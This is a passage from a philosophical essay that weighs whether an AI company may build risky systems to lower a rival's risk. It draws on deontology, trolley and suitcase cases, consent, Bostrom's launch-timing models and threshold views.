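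A simpler answer is that a constraint gives each person a reason not to kill, but no reason to reduce killing in general. *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* (2019) reports that many philosophers have given this answer, and raises a version of the paradox that involves only one person's conduct. Suppose a man has planted a bomb that will kill five people and can now stop it only by killing a sixth. By doing so, he would kill one person instead of five, yet it still seems wrong. If it is, the constraint can't just be a reason for each person to kill as few people as possible. It seems to concern what he owes the sixth person, which is roughly what Nozick and Kamm thought.

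### How much extra weight entry can bear

In the earlier rough model, a lower score is better. Abstaining scores 20 and building scores 10*w* + 7, so Firm A may build only if *w*, the extra weight on doing harm, is below 1.3.

Few people who believe in constraints would accept such a low figure. If the judge may not kill one man to save five, and *w* alone explains why, then *w* is at least 5. At that weight, Firm A would have to remove more than 50 points of Firm B's risk to make up for its own 10, and Firm B has only 20. Once *w* reaches 2, even making Firm B perfectly safe would not be enough, because building would score 10*w*, which is no better than the 20 for not building.

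Firm A would do much better to reduce its own risk. Suppose it could bring this down to 1 point while still lowering Firm B's to 7. Building would then score *w* + 7, which beats abstaining for any *w* below 13. Each point that Firm A takes off its own risk improves its score by *w*, while each point that it takes off Firm B's improves it by 1. So a company that wants to justify itself to people who believe in constraints should worry about its own systems before it worries about setting an example. (This assumes that we may multiply the probability of a harm by its size, which Tenenbaum denies.)

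### Whom the constraint protects

*Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, an essay on the doctrine of doing and allowing that Joe Carlsmith wrote before he joined Anthropic, helps to explain why the reduced-risk case is so awkward. He retells a story much like that of Bob and Victor, in which Maria may save her own life by leaving Wilfred to die at the roadside, but not by running him over. Carlsmith supposes that Wilfred doesn't care which way he dies. Wilfred minds losing his life, his family and everything else, and would give up nothing to be left to die rather than run over. It would be better to give money to his children than to spend it making sure that any avalanche that crushed him was one a bystander had failed to stop rather than one a bystander had started, which wouldn't help him.

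Yet Maria dies because of the difference between the two cases. Carlsmith thinks that if the difference matters that much, it should matter to somebody. It doesn't seem to matter to Wilfred, and Maria would surely rather live. We could say that Wilfred has reason to care about being wronged, but this assumes that killing wrongs him more than leaving him does, which is what we were trying to explain.

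Wilfred survives if Maria obeys the constraint, and so does the man whom the judge refuses to frame. But if Firm A obeys the constraint in the reduced-risk case, each person's chance of dying in the catastrophe is 20% rather than 17%, so the constraint makes nobody safer.

The best reply draws on Quinn and Woollard, who argued that the constraint protects a person's authority over their own body. Someone can violate that authority while improving the person's prospects. A surgeon who operates on a patient against her will wrongs her, even if the operation makes her more likely to survive. People have reason to want a say over what happens to their bodies, whatever they think about killing, so the reply doesn't seem circular. But Firm A's position then depends on whether people have had a say, or would agree if asked.

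Carlsmith doesn't conclude that we should give up constraints. He thinks they may be justified by their practical benefits, and he takes his intuitions about cases like Maria's seriously even where he can't explain them.

### Jim and the captain

Bernard Williams described a case in 1973 in which the potential victims want someone to kill one of them. Jim, a botanist, arrives in a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives as a warning to other protesters. Because Jim is an honoured visitor, the soldiers' captain offers him the privilege of shooting one captive. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free, but if he refuses, the soldiers will shoot all twenty. The captives beg him to accept.

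Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, but he denied that this was obvious. He thought utilitarians go wrong by holding Jim as responsible for what the captain does if Jim refuses as for what Jim does himself. Brandon Hogan discusses a similar case, in which B threatens to kill C and five others unless A kills C. Hogan argues that we can understand the link between A's refusal and the six killings as either strict causation or motive and influence, and that refusing isn't irrational on either reading. Firm A also relies on influence, and Firm B could become more careful without its help.

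Even so, many people who believe in constraints think that Jim may shoot. One plausible reason is that he makes none of the captives worse off, since the man he shoots would have died anyway and the others live.

Firm A, by contrast, would sometimes kill people who would otherwise have lived. Suppose that the two firms' failures are independent, and that Firm A's entry never causes Firm B to fail. Firm A's system causes a catastrophe in 10% of cases. In a fifth of those, or 2% of all cases, Firm B would have caused one anyway. In the other 8%, Firm A kills people who would have lived. Once Firm A enters, Firm B causes a catastrophe in 7% of cases, all of them among the 20% in which it would have done so by itself. So people die whether or not Firm A builds in 2 + 7 = 9% of cases, and Firm A's entry saves them in the other 11% of cases in which Firm B would have killed them.

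Jim's story would be more like this if the captain held a lottery, drawing one of a hundred tickets and shooting all the captives if the number is between 1 and 20. He then offers Jim a deal. The captain will shoot only on tickets 3 to 9, but Jim must shoot on tickets 1, 2 and 21 to 28. The captives should want Jim to accept, since the deal cuts the number of fatal tickets from 20 to 17. But if ticket 24 comes up, Jim has to shoot twenty people who would have gone home if he had refused.

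At that point Jim could and should break his promise. Firm A may not have that option, because its system may be impossible to stop by the time the company learns that it is dangerous.

Firm A resembles Jim more closely if its system tends to fail in the same circumstances as Firm B's. The figures below are percentages of all cases. The last column applies the extra weight *w* only when Firm A kills people who would otherwise have lived, following Kamm's suggestion that killing someone who would have died anyway can be morally like letting them die.

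| When Firm A's system fails | Entry kills people who would have lived | Entry saves people who would have died | People die either way | Entry scores better if *w* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only where Firm B's would have failed | 0 | 3 | 17 | any value |
| Independently of Firm B's | 8 | 11 | 9 | below about 1.38 |
| Only where Firm B's would not have failed | 10 | 13 | 7 | below 1.3 |

The truth probably lies between the top two rows. AI companies train their systems in similar ways, so the systems are likely to share faults. The more faults they share, the better the comparison with Jim fits. But it would be strange for Firm A to use this argument in public, since it would be claiming that its system is acceptable because it is dangerous in the same ways as its competitor's.

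The numbers also affect Nozick's answer to the paradox. The judge would sacrifice one man for five others, but if a catastrophe would kill everybody, Firm A doesn't sacrifice anyone for the sake of others. By building, it gives each person an 8% chance of dying when they would otherwise have lived and an 11% chance of living when they would otherwise have died. That is more like the visit to the dentist, or an operation that reduces a patient's chance of death from 20% to 17% but is sometimes fatal itself. The separateness of persons gives no reason against such an operation, although the surgeon still needs the patient's permission.

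The comparison with surgery works only for extinction. A smaller catastrophe would probably have different victims depending on whose system failed, so Firm A would be risking some people's lives to protect others, and Nozick's objection would apply again.

### People in suitcases

Much of the literature on appeals to each person's lower risk uses examples with people in suitcases. In the footbridge case, you can stop a runaway trolley only by pushing someone off a bridge into its path, and most people think you may not, even to save several lives. Now suppose that three people, A, B and C, are shut in identical suitcases, one on the bridge and two on the track, and nobody knows who is where. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge lowers each person's chance of death from two in three to one in three.

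In *Should we wish well to all?*, Hare (2016) argues that you should do what is expectedly best for everybody, which here means pushing. Some philosophers have tried to fit this into deontology by letting people break a constraint when doing so improves everyone's prospects. *People in Suitcases* (Kowalczyk 2022) calls this ex-ante deontology and argues against it. Ex-ante deontology would permit Firm A to build in the reduced-risk case, and so would Unruh's condition, which gives doing harm no extra weight when nobody's risk rises.

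In *The best argument against deontology is about suitcases*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog goes through Kowalczyk's objections. Suppose the suitcase on the bridge is so heavy that it takes an hour to push, and after half an hour you will see who is inside. Under ex-ante deontology, you should start pushing, because everyone's prospects improve, and then stop when you see that you are about to kill A in particular. The only result is that A is badly shaken. You could avoid this by never starting when you expect to stop. But suppose you can pull a lever either at noon, while the suitcases are shut, or at one o'clock, after everyone has looked out. Waiting would spare the two survivors an hour of screaming. Since you know you would refuse at one o'clock, you have to pull the lever at noon, which is worse for everybody.

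You could instead make a plan at noon and stick to it, but people could have made such plans about almost anything. If everyone would have been safer had you committed years ago to killing one whenever it saves two, then you should have made that commitment, and little remains of the constraint.

These objections are weaker against Firm A's case when everyone shares the same fate. Suppose Firm A learns halfway through building its system that the system will kill everyone and that Firm B's would have been harmless. Stopping is now best for everyone, and the constraint also requires it. In the suitcase case, by contrast, pushing still saves two people and kills one after we find out that A is on the bridge.

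For smaller catastrophes, the objections are more serious. Hare points out that knowing who someone is comes in degrees. You might see a red ear through a crack in the suitcase, then half of a face, and it is hard to believe that the push becomes wrong at some exact point. The view also gives you a strong reason not to look. A developer that avoided finding out which country's hospitals its system was likely to disable could keep claiming that it was lowering everyone's risk.

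Mahtani (2017) argues in *The ex ante pareto principle* that whether everyone's risk falls can also depend on how we describe people. If we call the three people A, B and C, pushing the suitcase improves each one's prospects. But if we describe one of them as "the person on the bridge", pushing turns that person's certain survival into certain death. In the extinction case, most ordinary descriptions give the same answer. For example, the risk to the oldest man in Peru and the risk to the newest employee of Firm A both fall from 20% to 17%. In a regional disaster, however, "people who live near Firm A's customers" may be in more danger than before.

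A deontologist could avoid all this by refusing to push even when the suitcases are shut. Hare argues against this refusal with a case involving three buttons. A second track runs beside the first, with its own bridge, three suitcases full of sand, and an approaching trolley. Button A moves A to the same position on the second track and then topples whichever suitcase is on that track's bridge. This lowers A's chance of death from two in three to one in three and affects nobody else, so it seems that you should press it. The same goes for buttons B and C. But if you press all three, you throw whoever was on the bridge in front of a trolley to save the other two, which is exactly what you refused to do before.

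Kowalczyk has a further case in which nobody is hidden. A, B and C take turns on the footbridge, with the other two on the track, and then A goes back to the bridge. You can push whoever is up there, or leave, which fixes everyone's position. Leaving at the very start slightly traumatises A. Now compare your options in pairs:

- Pushing C is better than waiting until the end and letting B and C die, because B lives and C dies either way.
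- The constraint favours leaving while C is on the bridge, which lets A and B die, over pushing C.
- Pushing B is better than that, because A lives and B dies either way.
- Repeating these two steps with B and then A on the bridge takes you to leaving at the very start, when B and C die and A is traumatised.
- But waiting until the end is better than that, because B and C die either way and A isn't traumatised.

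So each option seems worse than another one. Kowalczyk concludes that we have to choose between common-sense deontology and something closer to consequentialism, and chooses the latter. A deontologist might reply that a constraint only makes certain acts wrong, and doesn't rank leaving above pushing. That reply breaks the circle but leaves open which of the seven options you may take.

Huemer (2009), in *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, finds a related problem, in which two acts are each wrong but permissible in combination. In an AI version of the problem, one careful developer adds a point of risk in Europe and removes two in Asia, while another adds one in Asia and removes two in Europe. A constraint against harming some people for the greater benefit of others seems to forbid each developer from entering, although people on both continents are safer if both do.

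### Turning a trolley or starting one

Defenders of Firm A may prefer a simpler precedent. Philippa Foot described a trolley driver who can steer away from five people and kill one. She thought it permissible for him to turn, because he has to choose between killing five and killing one. Judith Jarvis Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch, who would be letting the five die if she did nothing. Most people still think she may turn the trolley. So a constraint against killing seems to have some exceptions when more lives are at stake.

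The extra weight *w* can't explain why the bystander may turn the trolley while the judge may not frame the man, since each would kill one person to save five. A common explanation is that the bystander redirects a threat that already exists. In one of Kamm's examples, someone could stop the trolley with a grenade, but a fragment would kill a person nearby. Most people who would turn the trolley think throwing the grenade is wrong.

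Firm A looks more like the person with the grenade. It builds a dangerous system of its own, which leads Firm B to slow down a little, but it doesn't steer Firm B's system towards fewer people. Firm A moves an existing danger, rather than adding a new one, only where it takes over projects, customers or staff that Firm B would otherwise have had.

Thomson later changed her mind about the bystander, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Suppose the bystander could also turn the trolley onto a third track, where it would kill her. Few of us would do that, and Thomson thought that if we wouldn't, we may not turn it onto a stranger either, just as we may not steal a wallet to give to charity. FitzPatrick replied that morality can't demand such an extreme sacrifice, but that the reasons to limit the damage remain strong. Thomson's objection has less force against Firm A, because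 its staff would share the risk from its AI with everyone else, although they also get salaries and shares for building it.

### The less brutal guard

The most hostile comparison comes from the argument over whether people who fear AI should support the least reckless companies. Astral Codex Ten mentions a Twitter poll that asked whether people would become concentration camp guards if they expected to get away with being only 90% as brutal as the average guard. (The comparison is unfair to most people who work on AI, whose products are useful and who don't want to hurt anyone.)

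If we count only the prisoners' interests, the case for taking the job looks stronger than the case for Firm A. Every prisoner suffers a little less, and nobody suffers who would otherwise have been spared. If a constraint may be broken whenever breaking it benefits everyone it is meant to protect, taking the job is permissible. Yet many people would be horrified by someone who took it and beat prisoners every day.

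The weights partly explain that reaction. The table lists deaths for Jim and the bystander, points of risk for Firm A, and percentages of the usual brutality for the guard.

| Agent | Harm the agent does | Harm others do if the agent acts | Harm if the agent refuses | Acting scores better if *w* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim | 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Bystander at the switch | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
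| Firm A, reduced-risk case | 10 | 7 | 20 | 1.3 |
| Less brutal guard | 90 | 0 | 100 | 1.11 |

By this measure, Firm A is much closer to the guard than to Jim. Astral Codex Ten's example of AI companies is even closer to the guard. In that example, one company's product has a 90% chance of ending the world and a rival's has an 80% chance of taking it over. If the two outcomes are equally bad, replacing the first product with the second is better only if *w* is below 1.125.

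But the weights leave out the worst thing about the guard, which is that he hurts people on purpose. Brutality is a necessary part of his job, whereas a catastrophe would mean that Firm A's plan had failed. A guard who took the job to smuggle food to prisoners, and who hit people only when someone was watching, would be more like a safety-motivated developer, and it is much less clear that he acts wrongly. He would still have to ask before each blow whether it was necessary. Firm A similarly has to ask whether it needs to take on all 10 points of risk to have its good influence, or whether it could have most of that influence with a smaller or less capable system.

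Astral Codex Ten tentatively concludes that people who support the less reckless companies aren't violating a constraint, because the norm against supporting AI companies has already broken down. The essay admits that the same reasoning would justify taking the guard's job.

### Which theories let Firm A build

The theories disagree about the reduced-risk case even when they start from the same figures.

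| Theory | May Firm A build? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Yes, and it probably should | The total risk falls from 20% to 17% |
| Extra weight on harm done | Only if *w* is below 1.3 | Firm A causes 10 points to remove 13 |
| Nozick's side-constraints | No, if a 10% risk of killing breaks the constraint | Preventing other people's violations is no excuse for one's own |
| Kamm's account | Probably not | Firm A creates a new threat, and people's inviolability doesn't depend on the number of deaths |
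| Quinn's and Woollard's accounts | Probably not without people's agreement | Firm A would be deciding what happens to other people's bodies |
| Ex-ante deontology, and Unruh's condition | Yes | Nobody's risk rises |
| A constraint that gives way only when no victim loses, as in Jim's case | Only if its system fails just where Firm B's would have | Otherwise it sometimes kills people who would have lived |

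Someone who accepts one of the theories that forbid entry also has to decide what to hope for. Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who defends consequentialism, presses this point in *The Cost of Constraints* (2021). Five murderers are each about to kill someone, and Protagonist can stop them all only by murdering a sixth person. Suppose that bystanders should prefer that he let the five die rather than kill one person to save them. Killing that person and saving the five is far better than killing that person and failing, so that all six die. The failed attempt is no worse than killing the sixth person for no reason while the five die. Five murders would therefore have to be far better than six. But the only difference is one more murder, and a bystander has no reason to mind Protagonist's murder more than any of the other five.

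Deontologists can avoid this problem by saying that the constraint governs what Protagonist may do but not what bystanders should want. In *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it*, Chappell calls this "quiet" deontology. "Robust" deontologists hold that bystanders should also want Protagonist to follow the constraint.

Quiet deontology would allow a member of the public to believe that Firm A acts wrongly by building and still be glad that it does. It would be odd for her to campaign to stop Firm A alone, since success would raise her own chance of being killed from 17% to 20%. She could sensibly campaign to stop both firms, because that would remove the risk from each of them. If she doubts that Firm A has made Firm B more careful, she has no reason to be glad that Firm A builds.

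## Consent, lost benefits and very large stakes

A member of the public might be glad that Firm A builds, but nobody has asked her. If Quinn and Woollard are right that the constraint protects people's authority over their own bodies, her permission matters, because having authority over something includes being able to give permission. Firm A could also argue that the constraint doesn't bind it because AI might cure the diseases that will otherwise kill most of the people it endangers, or because the number of lives at stake might be large enough to override any constraint.

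### The taxi driver's question

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), starts with a taxi ride. You are in the back with your two closest relatives when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so you tell him not to.

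Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was about to release GPT-5. The passengers know the odds, while nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model. The jump endangers four people, while a rogue AI might kill 8 billion (though GPT-5 could also do far more good than saving five minutes). The driver also asked the passengers, whereas Altman didn't ask the people he might be endangering. Häggström thinks each difference gives Altman more reason to hold back than the driver has. GPT-5 came out soon afterwards without a catastrophe, but that doesn't justify the decision to release it, just as a safe landing wouldn't justify the jump.

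If Firm A can't ask everyone, it could try to work out what risk a reasonable person would accept, but reasonable people differ. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest probability of extinction that someone would accept in exchange for continued AI development their "Faust parameter". His own is 2%, partly because AI might save us from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give a figure for his, but he says it is far below the present risk, which he thinks is in double digits.

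Medicine deals with such differences by requiring informed consent from each patient. Häggström explains why this is hard to extend to technologies that affect everyone. If everyone has a veto, one person can stop a project, and much of the technology that made people richer would never have been built. If the majority decides, the minority bears a risk it rejected. Hansson, whom Häggström cites, thinks a system without a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

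Häggström instead asks for democratic consent from the general population. He thinks this would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and he saw no such elections in 2025.

A vote doesn't give each person's consent the way a patient's signature gives hers. If my body is mine in Quinn's sense, my neighbours can't vote away my rights over it, just as they can't volunteer me for surgery. But a vote may be a fair way to settle a question that can have only one answer for everybody, and if Firm A builds, nobody can opt out of living in a world where it has. In the reduced-risk case, a single veto would leave everyone else with a 20% risk when they might have preferred 17%. The objector wouldn't be harming them, but it is hard to believe that she should decide for all of them.

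Firm A might say that it doesn't need to ask for consent, since anyone who understood the numbers would agree to a lower risk. Doctors reason this way about unconscious patients, but they aren't allowed to when the patient can answer. Firm A's potential victims can answer, and a company whose products reach hundreds of millions of people can hardly say that it has no way to ask the public.

### Public support and the polls

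On 22 October 2025, a group of scientists and public figures, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, called for a ban on superintelligence (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Under their Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute organised, the ban would last until there is a broad scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". Over 50,000 people signed the statement, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

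The second condition is separate from the first, so the signatories would want the public's agreement even for a system that scientists considered safe. The statement doesn't say how to measure this agreement, or whether "the public" means Americans or everyone.

Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* summarises a US poll that the institute published at the same time. In the poll, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the existing unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because someone can want regulation and still want their country to develop it first.

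News organisations have since found similar unease:

- In an AP-NORC poll, 64% said that AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).
- A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September 2026 found that 55% thought slowing AI down would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. Safe development mattered more than staying ahead of other countries to 73%, as The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports.
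- In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 33% saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction, and 57% called AI bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

The main finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) is that people who want AI to slow down don't necessarily want it to stop. These polls cover only the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. Their questions are also about the whole industry, so someone who says AI is moving too fast may still prefer a race that includes a careful company to one that doesn't.

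So the polls don't show that people would refuse Firm A. But Firm A needs people to give their consent, and not refusing isn't the same as consenting. A patient who asks her surgeon to slow down, for example, hasn't agreed to the operation.

### Bostrom's surgery

People might agree more readily if they thought harder about what they stand to gain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make extinction a serious topic, sets out the gains in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He argues that building superintelligence is more like a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what we wanted might cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

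His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch lowered everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching then gives each person an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years, which exceeds 40 if *x* is below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years to the 40, the break-even risk is 1 − 40/60, or one in three.

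Developers could also launch later. If researchers can make the system safer in the meantime, waiting lowers the risk of the launch, though some people will die before it happens. The table gives the waiting times that maximise average remaining life in a slightly more detailed model from the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Risk if launched today | Safety work achieves nothing | It removes 10% of the remaining risk each year | It removes 50% each year |
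|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 95% | Launch now | Wait 15.5 years | Wait 4.8 years |

The eight-month wait in the middle column illustrates the trade-off. Someone with 40 years left on average has about a 2.5% chance of dying in the next year. Dying then would deprive them of the long life only if the launch would have worked, which has an 80% chance, so a year's delay lowers their chance of reaching it by about 2 points. Safety work that removes a tenth of a 20% risk raises that chance by about 2 points. At first the gain is very slightly larger than the loss, so a short wait is worthwhile. As the risk falls, further work removes less of it, and waiting stops being worthwhile.

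Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study, so he favours moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before releasing it fully. He counts only people who are already alive, leaving future generations for later work, and says the analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reply that appears to be his says that counting only existing people isn't the moral view he would endorse all things considered.

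### Häggström's reply

These disclaimers didn't satisfy Häggström. His reply, *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of arguing for haste in a way that lets him deny recommending it. It notes that immediate launch can be the best option in Bostrom's models even at a 95% risk of disaster. In the table, that happens only if safety work achieves nothing, but a reader who remembers just the 97% figure could easily miss that condition.

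Häggström also complains that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what living people want. Häggström cares about people who haven't been born, so a sum of his own life-years doesn't capture his preferences. In his 2025 paper he called future lives an impractical detour in arguing about AI risk, but that was a point about persuasion. He also doubts that an ordinary person would accept a 20% or even a 1% chance of dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom does consider people who are cautious about gambling with their lives, and finds that this caution lengthens the best delays without changing the general picture. But he takes the amount of caution from health economics, and surveys about medical treatment may be a poor guide to a bet on everybody's survival.

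The most serious complaint is that the paper never mentions consent. Häggström calls this a "shockingly elitist mindset" and asks for agreement from a solid majority of the world's population.

The tone is harsh, but Bostrom's own analogy supports the complaint. A heart patient decides whether to have an operation based on how much risk she can tolerate and how much she values the extra years. Here there are 8 billion patients, and they would not all make the same choice. Bostrom himself says that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and healthy. A dying woman might sensibly accept a 20% risk for a chance of a cure, but she would also be accepting it for her grandchildren, who could wait for a safer system.

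### Is withholding a cure a harm?

The lost benefits create a second comparison between doing and allowing harm. Firm A may kill people if it builds, but if it stays out, people may die of diseases that its system would have cured. A developer who wants to build can therefore argue that people may die either way.

On the accounts in this report, though, the two groups of victims are in different positions. A scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure hasn't killed the patients who die that year. The disease killed them, and they had no claim on her future work. If Firm A never develops the cure, it has at most allowed their deaths, which is easier to justify than killing them.

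Opponents of a compulsory pause have a stronger case against governments. Someone who stops an operation at gunpoint hasn't merely allowed the patient to die, and a government that forbids companies to develop a cure may look more like the gunman than the retired scientist. Both acts fit Hanser's category of preventing people from being saved. But whether such an act is wrong depends partly on what the rescue would involve. In Kamm's story, the driver can get five people to the anti-venom only by running over a sixth. A police officer who blocks her car prevents the five from being saved, but he doesn't seem to wrong them. A ban on a harmless cancer drug would be like the gunman's act, but a ban on a system that might kill everyone would be more like the officer's.

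Suppose we give doing harm extra weight in Bostrom's calculation, so that each of the 40 years a catastrophe would take from a person counts *w* times as much as a year a cure would add. Launching gains (1 − *x*) × 1,360 years on average and takes away 40*x*, so it is better when *x* is below 34/(34 + *w*). If *w* is 10, a heavy weight, the break-even risk only falls from 97% to 77%. If success would add just 20 years, launching is better when *x* is below 1/(1 + 2*w*), and the same weight lowers the break-even risk from 33% to under 5%.

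So a weight offers little protection against a promise of 1,400 years. Someone who thinks that people's authority over their bodies rules out the launch will object to weights for this reason. Large benefits give people a reason to consent, but on this view they can't replace consent.

There is a further problem with using the benefits to defend Firm A in particular, because in the invented cases Firm B builds whether or not Firm A does. The world has an 80% chance of getting the cures if Firm A stays out and, in the reduced-risk case, an 83% chance if it builds. Firm A can take full credit for the cures only if nobody else would have produced them, and then it must take responsibility for all the danger too. A company that says "someone else would build it anyway" can't also argue that the sick will die unless it builds.

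Firm A can still say that it brings the cures forward. If it hastened them by seven weeks, and they could have prevented every death in that time, it would save about 8.3 million people. One percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so even on this unrealistically generous assumption, the seven weeks would offset only about a tenth of a percentage point of that risk.

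The cures may also be possible without superintelligence. Several supporters of the 2025 statement want AI tools that solve particular medical problems without outperforming people at nearly everything. Nobody knows how much such tools could achieve, but any success would reduce what people lose by waiting. Bostrom accepts the general point, writing that if other medicine were about to slow age-related decline by 90%, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years' time.

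### When the numbers are very large

Few people believe that a constraint must hold whatever the consequences. Nozick, who thought of rights as side-constraints, left open whether we may violate them to avoid what he called "catastrophic moral horror". Threshold deontologists say we may, once enough lives are at stake.

The obvious objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, why may you kill one person to save 1,000 but not to save 999? The legal philosopher Larry Alexander pressed this objection in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) and added another. Suppose 999 people are in danger. If you push one more person into the same danger, you may then kill an innocent person to save all 1,000. It seems absurd that endangering someone could make the killing permissible.

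Defenders can reply that many real distinctions have no exact boundary. Nobody can say how many grains of sand make a heap, but three grains aren't a heap and a lorryload is. Likewise, five lives may clearly be too few and a million clearly enough, even if no particular number marks the change. This reply works better against the question about 999 people than against Alexander's other case, because pushing enough extra people into danger would still raise the number from clearly too few to clearly enough.

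In the reduced-risk case, Firm A prevents 240 million expected deaths by building. If the threshold is a fixed number of lives, such as a million, this is far above it.

But a fixed threshold gives bad answers when the agent would also do a great deal of harm. It would allow a general to kill 10 million civilians to save 11 million others, because the net gain is a million. A more plausible threshold rises with the harm the agent does. If killing one person requires saving 1,000, killing 10 million requires saving 10 billion. In expectation, Firm A saves only 1.3 lives for each one it takes, which is fewer than the five the judge would have saved by framing one man and far below the rising threshold.

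Firm A can object that the general kills some people to save others, whereas extinction threatens the same people whoever causes it. The objection is fair, but it relies on the lower risk to each person. The number of lives at stake doesn't make it stronger, since it would be just as good with a population of eight thousand.

### Anyone who trusts their own estimate

Even a fixed threshold becomes dangerous when the harm is extinction. If a million lives are enough, a group need only believe it can lower the chance of extinction by one-eightieth of a percentage point. If it counts future people, an even smaller reduction is enough. Häggström quotes Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth, so lowering the chance of extinction by one in ten billion would save a million expected lives, and almost any group could claim to do that.

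The permission would also extend to Firm A's opponents. Saboteurs convinced that Firm A was raising the risk could use the same arithmetic to justify attacking its data centres, even if the night staff died. Both groups would have crossed the threshold by their own estimates, and at least one would be wrong. Altman gave the UN Security Council a similar warning about companies that think only they can be trusted.

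Having many such groups makes the problem worse. In 2016, Bostrom and two colleagues called this the "unilateralist's curse". When several groups can each act alone, the one with the most optimistic estimate tends to act, even if the others are right. Suppose that adding a sixth frontier company would make everyone less safe, and that five groups are each considering it. If each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly concluding that its entry would help, the chance that at least one enters is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, even if every founder is intelligent, careful and sincere.

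Founders may not be neutral judges either. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), it can be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, but people who care mainly about their own survival should accept even larger risks.

Three percentage points is also a very small difference to estimate. The Straits Times reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Other informed people put it far lower. The relevant figure is the effect of one company's existence on that risk, which is even harder to estimate. A reasonable estimate might range from a reduction of several points to an increase of several points.

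The constraint is still not absolute. If Firm B's system were certain to kill everyone, and Firm A could cut that risk to 10% by building first, it would be fanatical to tell Firm A not to build. People with no stake in the company should also be able to see the evidence for a gap that large. If the gap were three percentage points, Firm A would be asking everyone else to rely on its judgement of itself. It would have a better case if the estimate came from outsiders with full access to its systems and nothing to gain, and if the people who bear the risk had accepted it.

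## Refusing to build as a rule for every developer

Firm A's case for building depends on its own estimate of its good influence, and groups with much worse judgement could make a similar estimate. Some people think this is the best reason for the constraint. On their view, a rule against building dangerous AI works only if developers follow it even when they calculate that they should break it. One benefit is that each developer can then count on the others to do the same.

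Quinn and Woollard defended the constraint differently, by arguing that people have authority over their own bodies. A consequentialist can accept a rule that is justified by its results. But if you keep a rule because of its good results, it is unclear why you should keep it when you can see that breaking it would do more good, a problem the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called "rule worship".

### Norms that other people have already broken

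Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answers Smart's question with the example of assassination, which he thinks even people who can foresee the results should refrain from. He then tries to identify which other rules, or "deontological bars", work like this.

He starts with the familiar formula that you should act as if everyone were going to follow your rule. This forbids assassination, but it also seems to require Ukraine to abolish its army, which would end war if every country did the same but would be disastrous if only Ukraine did it.

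His second attempt is the rule that you shouldn't be the first to break a norm that generally works. Under this rule Ukraine can now keep its army, but a blogger may also exaggerate the merits of an excellent charity to win it more donations, because the internet clearly has no working norm against mild misinformation. Alexander thinks the exaggeration would still be wrong.

So he settles on a third version, that you shouldn't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so that following it would let your enemy take advantage of you. Other bloggers' exaggerations aren't directed at him and don't guarantee that he loses, so he has to stay honest. He admits the rule is vague. If honesty cost him 10% of his subscribers, he thinks he would have to accept it, but he can't say how large a loss would justify exaggerating, or whether any would.

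Alexander wanted a rule he could apply to both sides of a dispute among people who fear AI. He excuses those who support the least irresponsible companies, partly because the industry, with tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars, has already broken the norm against supporting AI companies, and partly because he can't find another group that is holding back and would be betrayed.

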